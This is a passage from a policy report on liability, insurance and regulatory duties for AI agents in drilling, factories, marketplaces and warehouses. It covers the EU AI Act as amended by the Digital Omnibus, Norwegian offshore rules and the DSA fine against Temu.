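Some lawyers doubt that new technology needs its own law. Judge Frank Easterbrook made the classic case in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), arguing that general rules on property and contract work better than special rules for each new subject. Two examples involving agents give his view some support. The Ninth Circuit decided Amazon's appeal under a statute from the 1980s, and drilling companies can divide the cost of an agent's accident with indemnities they wrote for human error.

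By contrast, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that when a machine learns from experience, its maker can no longer predict what it will do, so nobody can fairly be held responsible. This is persuasive about moral blame but weaker about liability. The supplier in the drilling example only needed to foresee that an untested change in the handling of missing data could be dangerous, not that there would be a fire at 03:24.

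The more serious problem is the cost of proof. Suppose an injured worker would recover $400,000 if they won and has a 50% chance of winning, but needs $250,000 of expert work to interpret the agent's records. The expected recovery is only $200,000, so the worker drops the claim, even if the law is on their side. If disclosure and presumptions raise the chance of winning to 80% and cut the cost to $150,000, the expected recovery rises to $320,000 and the claim is worth bringing.

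The European Commission also tried to close this gap for negligence claims. In 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, seeing no prospect of agreement. People injured by a defective product still benefit from the new product directive, but someone whose claim concerns how a company used a non-defective agent, for example by setting its limits too wide, has to rely on national law and its ordinary rules of proof.

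Existing law works reasonably well between large companies that can negotiate contracts and afford experts, but less well for injured workers outside the EU and for small businesses whose losses fall outside product liability rules.

### What insurers cover and exclude

An operating company's control-of-well insurance typically pays to regain control of a well and redrill it. Whether it pays after an agent's mistake can depend on the policy's clause about computers. LMA5403, a standard clause in the London marine market, excludes losses from a computer that someone used to inflict harm, but not other computer failures that the policy would otherwise cover. The insurance could therefore pay for a blowout that happened because the agent misread a frozen meter, but not for one that a hacker used the agent to cause. The company would need the agent's log to show the insurer which had happened.

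General liability insurance pays when a company injures other people or damages their property. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The exclusions define generative AI broadly, as a model that is trained on data and can create content or responses. An LLM agent that orders goods would fall under that definition. A drilling optimiser probably wouldn't, although an insurer might argue that the set-point it produces is a "response". For directors' and professional liability policies, the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much wider exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI.

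Other insurers sell cover for AI itself. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies from Lloyd's of London underwriters that pay for certain losses when an AI tool performs much worse than it did when the cover began. To claim, a company has to show how well the agent worked at that point, so it needs dated test results for the version it was using then.

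Many older insurance policies don't mention AI, and neither the company nor the insurer knows how a court would read them. Before an agent goes live, the company can give its insurers an example like the hypothetical rig accident and ask them to confirm in writing which policy would cover each loss.

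## Meeting the duties regulators impose

An agent's legal duties depend more on what it does and where it runs than on its technology. The same software can be subject to almost no special rules when it controls a factory's cooling-water pump, but strict ones when it controls a pump that supplies a town's water. Most of these rules apply before anything goes wrong, unlike liability law.

| What the agent does | Main rules | Who bears the duty | From |
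|---|---|---|---|
| Only schedules maintenance | Usually just the AI Act's duty on staff training | Supplier and operating company | In force |
| Performs a safety function in a new machine | EU Machinery Regulation | Maker of the machine or safety component | 20 January 2027, with AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 |
| Protects the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | EU AI Act | Supplier and operating company | 2 December 2027 |
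| Drills a well off Norway | Norwegian petroleum safety regulations | Operating company and rig owner | In force |
| Ranks other sellers' goods | EU Digital Services Act | Marketplace | In force |
| Rates warehouse workers or assigns tasks by their behaviour | EU AI Act | Supplier and employer | 2 December 2027 |

Most duties in the AI Act of 2024 concern systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops and supplies a system, and the deployer is the company that uses it, which in this report is usually the operating company. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and by a year for AI built into regulated products.

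### When a factory agent is a safety component

AI in a factory product is high-risk if the AI is a safety component of the product or the product itself, and if certain EU safety laws cover the product and require an outside body to assess it.

The Omnibus narrowed the first condition. The official text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. Software used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, efficiency or convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

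For an agent that schedules maintenance, the answer depends on what happens when it is wrong:

- **The pump cools a production line.** If the agent misses a worn bearing, the line stops and the company loses money. Nobody is in danger, so the agent is not a safety component.
- **The pump cools a chemical reactor with its own safety system.** If the agent postpones a repair and the pump fails, the safety system should close the feed valve. But in the earlier example that system fails once in 100 demands, and the law sets no threshold for when a failure "would endanger" someone.
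- **The agent schedules tests of the safety system.** If it drops a test, a stuck valve may go unnoticed until the reactor overheats. The agent's failure endangers people, even if the supplier sells it as a way to save time.

In the third case, the agent may still fall outside the high-risk class, because the definition covers a component of a product or of another AI system. A scheduling program that a company buys separately and runs on its office network is not obviously part of the valve. The company should record why it considers the agent outside the class and reassess this whenever it gives the agent new powers.

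An LLM agent is harder to classify because the same product can order stationery or schedule valve tests. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft guidelines that the European Commission issued in May 2026 for such general-purpose systems. Under the draft, a provider that wants to stay outside the high-risk class has to exclude high-risk uses in all its materials, including instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if those materials suggest such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

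An operating company can also become the provider by changing an agent's intended purpose in a way that makes the agent high-risk. Under the amended Act, the original supplier must then hand over technical documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing. The supplier has none of these duties if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, so a buyer should check for such a clause before connecting an office agent to plant safety systems.

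Outside the high-risk class, the one remaining duty for both companies is to take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who use the system. The Omnibus no longer requires them to ensure a sufficient level of literacy.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 of the AI Act mainly binds providers, who must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe stop. The article doesn't say how quickly they must be able to do any of this, so a stop button that nobody could press in time might pass a quick inspection, even though it would hardly make oversight effective.

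Article 26 binds the deployer, which must:

- use the system according to its instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that the input data is relevant and representative, as far as it controls that data
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months
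- inform workers and their representatives before using the system at work

Six months is the minimum period for keeping logs, and a company that deletes them at that point may have no evidence to offer if an injured person sues years later. Breaches of these duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the lower of the two applies.

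The duties apply to older systems only after a significant change in design. According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), one unit lawfully on the market before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. A supplier could sell one water-pump agent in November 2027 and 500 identical ones in 2029, and none would have to meet the high-risk requirements. The exemption is less secure for an agent that its supplier retrains every month, because the preamble does not specify how much retraining counts as a significant change.

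### How the Omnibus moved machinery

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation to Section B of Annex I, the part of the Act's product list to which only a few of its articles apply. The European Parliament and Council justify the move on the grounds that the two laws overlap.

Instead, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 14 on human oversight, and its rules on quality management, providers' logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The maker of a robot will therefore have to design it for human oversight, but the Commission does not have to carry over the duty in Article 26 for the factory using the robot to assign a competent supervisor. The factory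 still has duties as an employer under general EU law on work equipment, such as training and inspection.

Pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres stayed in Section A, where the AI Act's own requirements apply. A single plant may therefore be under two regimes from August 2028. Article 26 would cover an AI system that protects a boiler from excess pressure, but not one that stops a robot arm before it hits someone.

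The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, about 18 months before the new AI requirements are due. It already has some rules for machines with self-evolving behaviour. Such a machine may not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. It must also record data on safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. An outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning with self-evolving behaviour. A maker might argue that a model trained once and then frozen is not self-evolving.

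Harmonised standards give makers a recognised way to show that they comply with a regulation. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the standards under this regulation do not yet cover AI, but its essential safety requirements still apply in full. Until they do, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to assess risks against current technical standards. Once standards for the AI Act exist, makers can also rely on those until the machinery standards are ready.

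A factory that adds an agent to a machine it already owns can take on the maker's duties if the maker did not plan for the change, the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs additional protection, such as a modified safety control system. An agent that only adjusts a pump's speed within the maker's limits is unlikely to meet these conditions, but one that lets a robot work outside its fence might.

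### Does the AI Act reach a drilling rig?

Annex III covers safety components in critical infrastructure, but only for digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not cover oil, although the EU directive on the resilience of critical companies includes oil production. An agent on an oil well therefore falls outside this part of Annex III, even if its failure would be dangerous.

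It is less clear whether drilling a gas well counts as supplying gas. EU gas-market law uses "supply" for the sale of gas to customers and treats production separately. The AI Act does not define the word, but if it has the same meaning there, drilling does not count. An exploration well is even less likely to count because it may never produce any gas.

The product route also has limited reach. The Machinery Regulation excludes mobile offshore units and the machinery installed on them, so it does not cover a floating rig's hoist. The EU law on pressure equipment excludes blowout preventers and other well-control equipment. The Machinery Regulation does cover a rig on land, but since the Omnibus, this no longer makes Articles 14 and 26 apply. The offshore regulators' rules therefore matter most for a drilling agent.

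### Norway's technology-neutral rules

Norway's petroleum regulations state the result a company has to achieve and leave the method to the company. Such rules are called performance-based. Havtil's *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), a letter to operating companies, rig owners and onshore plants, explains that the existing rules apply to AI without any amendment. It then goes through them one by one:

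| Existing rule | What it means for an agent |
|---|---|
| Criteria for new technology must represent the conditions of use | Tests have to cover failures and accidents as well as normal operation |
| Shutdown, process safety and gas-detection systems must work independently of others | The same independence is necessary if a company builds AI into them |
| Staff must be able to monitor and control safety matters at all times | The company needs enough trained people on shift |
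| Information on screens must be correct and easy to understand | The screen has to show the agent's limits and uncertainty |
| A maintenance programme must prevent dangerous faults | The company has to look for errors in the model throughout its life |
| Documents must show that the company planned the work prudently | The company needs records of the training data, testing and validation |
| Employees must be able to take part in safety matters | Users and their representatives join in developing and introducing the agent |

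A company needs more than the supplier's brochure to answer these points. Havtil used the rule on new technology when it ordered Vår Energi to qualify its automated drilling systems.

The regulations also require a company to choose the solution that reduces risk most, unless its cost is significantly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a second flow meter would cost $150,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a $50 million blowout by 0.2 percentage points. The expected saving is $100,000 a year, so a simple comparison of costs and benefits would reject the meter. Under the Norwegian rule, the company would probably have to install it, because the cost is only 1.5 times the benefit. When too little is known about the effects of a technology, the company must also choose solutions that reduce the uncertainty. Havtil considers that the basis for decisions about AI in safety-related systems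 is still limited and concludes that the precautionary principle must apply.

### British and American rules

In British waters, the company responsible for an installation must have a safety case, a document that shows how it controls the risk of major accidents. The regulator must accept the safety case before the installation operates. The company must also have independent specialists verify the parts whose failure could cause or substantially contribute to a major accident. The 2015 regulations include computer programs among those parts, so a drilling agent that can cause a kick seems to count as one of them.

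US federal offshore rules combine required safety procedures with fixed numerical limits. Each operating company must run a safety management system that includes hazard analysis and a written procedure for changes, which would normally cover introducing an agent or making a major update to it. The weight of the drilling mud must also stay at least half a pound per gallon below the weight that would crack the rock, unless the company justifies a smaller margin in its permit application.

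In the earlier drilling example, the rock 10,000 feet down cracks at 5,400 psi, which corresponds to mud of about 10.4 pounds a gallon. The mud weighed 10 pounds a gallon, so the well lacked the normal half-pound margin, which equals 0.052 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 260 psi. The full margin would have absorbed the 215 psi that pumping and cuttings together added at the faster drilling rate. An inspector can check whether a well meets this rule with a calculator, without knowing how the agent works.

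These federal offshore rules do not apply to a rig in the Permian Basin. The main US workplace rule on preventing releases of dangerous chemicals exempts oil and gas drilling, so the main requirements for a land rig are state well rules and the employer's general duty to keep the workplace free of serious recognised hazards.

### What a marketplace has to explain about its ranking

The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets rules for recommender systems on online platforms, which publish material from others. A retailer that sells only its own products is not a platform, so these rules do not apply to it. They apply once other sellers can list products on its site, though small companies are exempt.

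A marketplace must state in its terms which criteria matter most in its recommendations and why, and describe any options for changing them. In the kettle example, it would list the chance of a purchase, the profit and the stock level. It does not have to publish the formula, so a seller can learn that profit counts but not how much.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties once the Commission designates them as very large. They must offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling the customer. They must also assess the systemic risks of their service, including the spread of illegal products, every year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on risk. They must then reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit.

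These rules cover suggestions on a platform's own pages, so they do not fit well with a purchasing agent that compares several shops from the customer's browser. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. That duty protects people, so it does not require an agent to identify itself to a shop's server. For AI built into a very large platform, such as a marketplace's own shopping assistant, the DSA's risk assessment comes first, but the Commission's AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act.

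### Temu, AliExpress and Shein

In May 2026, the European Commission fined the marketplace Temu €200 million for a poor risk assessment. According to *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), Temu's 2024 assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site. The assessment also did not properly examine how recommender systems and paid influencers could spread illegal products.

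As part of the investigation, an independent organisation bought products on Temu and tested them. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys posed medium to serious risks. The results show that Temu could have obtained better evidence by testing products itself. They don't show what share of all goods on Temu is unsafe, because the tests covered selected categories and the announcement gives no exact figures.

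Temu called the fine disproportionate and objected that it concerned the company's first assessment, not its current systems, according to Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks*. The legal maximum for such a fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* reports a separate preliminary finding that Temu failed to take effective measures against illegal products.

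On 26 October, the Commission accepted Temu's action plan. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* describes five measures, including examining whether the recommender systems spread illegal goods and finding reliable ways to measure improvement. Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment.

A marketplace could measure how much its recommender spreads unsafe products by comparing their share of the catalogue with their share of recommendations. If 0.2% of products later prove unsafe but receive 0.6% of recommendations, the recommender shows them three times as often as random selection would. The marketplace should make the same comparison for plain search results, because popular products would get more views there too.

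The case also shows that enforcement can be slow. The Commission opened its investigation on 31 October 2024 and imposed the fine 574 days later. A dangerous heater selling 400 units a day would have reached about 230,000 homes in that time.

The Commission has looked at recommenders on other marketplaces. In June 2025, it made commitments from AliExpress binding, including some on the transparency of its recommendations. It also found, preliminarily, that the company had underestimated the risk of illegal products. In February 2026, it opened proceedings against Shein over possible breaches involving illegal products, addictive design and the transparency of its recommender.

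### Stopping sales of unsafe goods

Product-safety law sets shorter deadlines. Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, in force since December 2024, a marketplace has two working days to carry out an authority's order to remove a dangerous product and three to deal with safety notices from anyone else. A product named in a Friday order can therefore stay on sale until Tuesday. The regulation also requires retailers that sell their own stock to stop selling a product they know to be dangerous and help recall it.

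In the US, companies must generally tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning that a product may present a substantial hazard. A company that uses an agent to scan customer complaints should therefore decide who receives the agent's warnings at weekends. If the agent flagged "smoke" in 30 reviews and nobody looked at them, the company would find that hard to explain to the regulator.

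### Software that manages warehouse workers

Annex III of the EU AI Act covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers, or assigns tasks based on their behaviour or personal characteristics. A dispatch program that gives the next item to the nearest free worker may not be covered. A program that gives the heaviest shelves to the workers with the fastest scanning records is covered, as is one that rates workers by those records. Employers that use a covered program will have the duties in Article 26 from 2 December 2027. Those duties don't apply to an agent that only ranks products for sale, even though its promotions may set the pace of work in the warehouse.

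The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must write into national law by 2 December 2026, separately protects couriers who work through delivery apps. It requires a person, not software, to make any decision to suspend or dismiss them.

California regulates the pace of work instead of the technology. Since 2022, large warehouse employers there have had to give workers a written description of any quota, and they may not enforce one that prevents people from taking breaks or using the toilet. A worker with a quota of 300 items an hour falls 25 items behind during a five-minute trip to the toilet, and the employer may not punish them for that. In 2024 the state fined Amazon $5.9 million over two warehouses. Amazon disputed the fine and denied having fixed quotas, but the state's labour commissioner considered comparing workers with their peers to be the kind of system the law was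 meant to prevent.

### Detailed rules and performance-based rules

Detailed rules are easy to check, but they cover only the problems their writers foresaw. In the previous section's hypothetical rig accident, a software update made the agent reuse the last reading when the flow meter failed. A rule on mud weight would not have covered that. A ban on old readings would have, but someone would have had to think of it in advance, and a sensible exception for a two-second gap would have made the rule longer.

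Testing under Norway's rules could have caught the fault, because tests of new technology must cover failures. But this works only if the company thinks to test for a failed flow meter and repeats the test after each update. The regulator also needs staff who can judge the quality of an assessment, however long it is. Vår Energi accepted its suppliers' assessments of two programs, and Temu relied on information about its whole industry. Both companies had to assess their own risks and could largely choose how, and in both cases the weakness was found only when a regulator checked.

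The two kinds of rule also distribute costs differently. Suppose a supplier sells the same agent to 50 rigs, each run by a different company. A single product assessment might cost $400,000, or $8,000 per rig, while 50 separate qualifications at $60,000 each would cost $3 million. The separate tests are worth the extra money only if they examine what differs between rigs, such as the sensors, the crew's training and the other alarms in the cabin. Having the supplier test the software once and each company test the handover to its own drillers would be cheaper, and neither kind of rule prevents that.

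### Does the AI Act fit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act was designed for systems with clear boundaries, stable risks and a clear division of roles. An agent can choose new tools and steps after its release, so the provider cannot assess every risk in advance. Knowledge of the agent is also split between the company that built the underlying model, which knows how the model behaves in general, and the company operating the agent, which knows which valves or bank accounts the agent can reach.

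Their criticism of Article 15, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy, is more specific. Accuracy presupposes a correct answer, and many of an agent's tasks have none. Whether to postpone a pump's repair until October, for instance, depends on how the company weighs overtime against risk. They consider the Act's robustness requirement, that a system cope with errors and faults, closer to what matters but hard for agents to meet in practice. They also find its human oversight provisions ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

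This argument is strongest for LLM agents. Engineers can measure failure predictors and drilling optimisers quite well under Article 15, because they can check whether the predictor flagged the bearing that failed and whether the optimiser kept the pressure within limits. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that the amended duty on suppliers to share documentation and known failures also addresses part of the complaint about divided knowledge.

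The Act's scope is a bigger problem than its wording for agents that move equipment and goods. Gardhouse and colleagues focus on high-risk agents that run on the most capable general-purpose models. Most maintenance schedulers, drilling optimisers and product recommenders are not high-risk under the Act, so improving Article 15 would not affect them.

### The industry's case against further rules

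Companies complain most about overlap and timing. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the EU to suspend the AI Act's main duties for two years. Their complaint about timing was reasonable, because the standards meant to show companies how to comply were late. The European Parliament and Council concede in the Omnibus that the burden had become "heavier than expected", and they accepted the argument about overlap for machinery. Late standards justify postponing the duties, but they do not by themselves justify permanently reducing them.

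Amazon challenged its designation as a very large platform under the DSA in court, arguing among other things that marketplaces do not create systemic risks. The EU's General Court rejected the challenge in November 2025. The tests of chargers and toys in the Temu case support the court's view that a large marketplace can expose many people to dangerous goods.

A better argument is that the fixed costs of heavy rules can protect large suppliers from new competitors. A $400,000 assessment costs $8,000 per customer for a supplier with 50 customers, but $200,000 per customer for a supplier with two. The Omnibus addresses this by simplifying documentation for small and medium-sized companies, but they still have to do the tests.

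Rules can also delay equipment that makes work safer. Robots that handle drill pipe keep people off the dangerous rig floor, so a year's delay may cause injuries that no regulator will count. Regulators can reduce this harm by allowing supervised trials, as EU countries may now do for AI in machinery. The argument against delay is much weaker for software that only speeds up drilling or sales, because delaying it mostly costs money.

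Finally, companies can argue that existing safety law already covers their agents. That is true in Norway, and Havtil takes the same position. The argument is less convincing for a land rig in Texas, where the main rule on preventing chemical accidents exempts drilling, or for a European factory, where two laws may both leave out the duty to assign a trained supervisor to a machine's AI.
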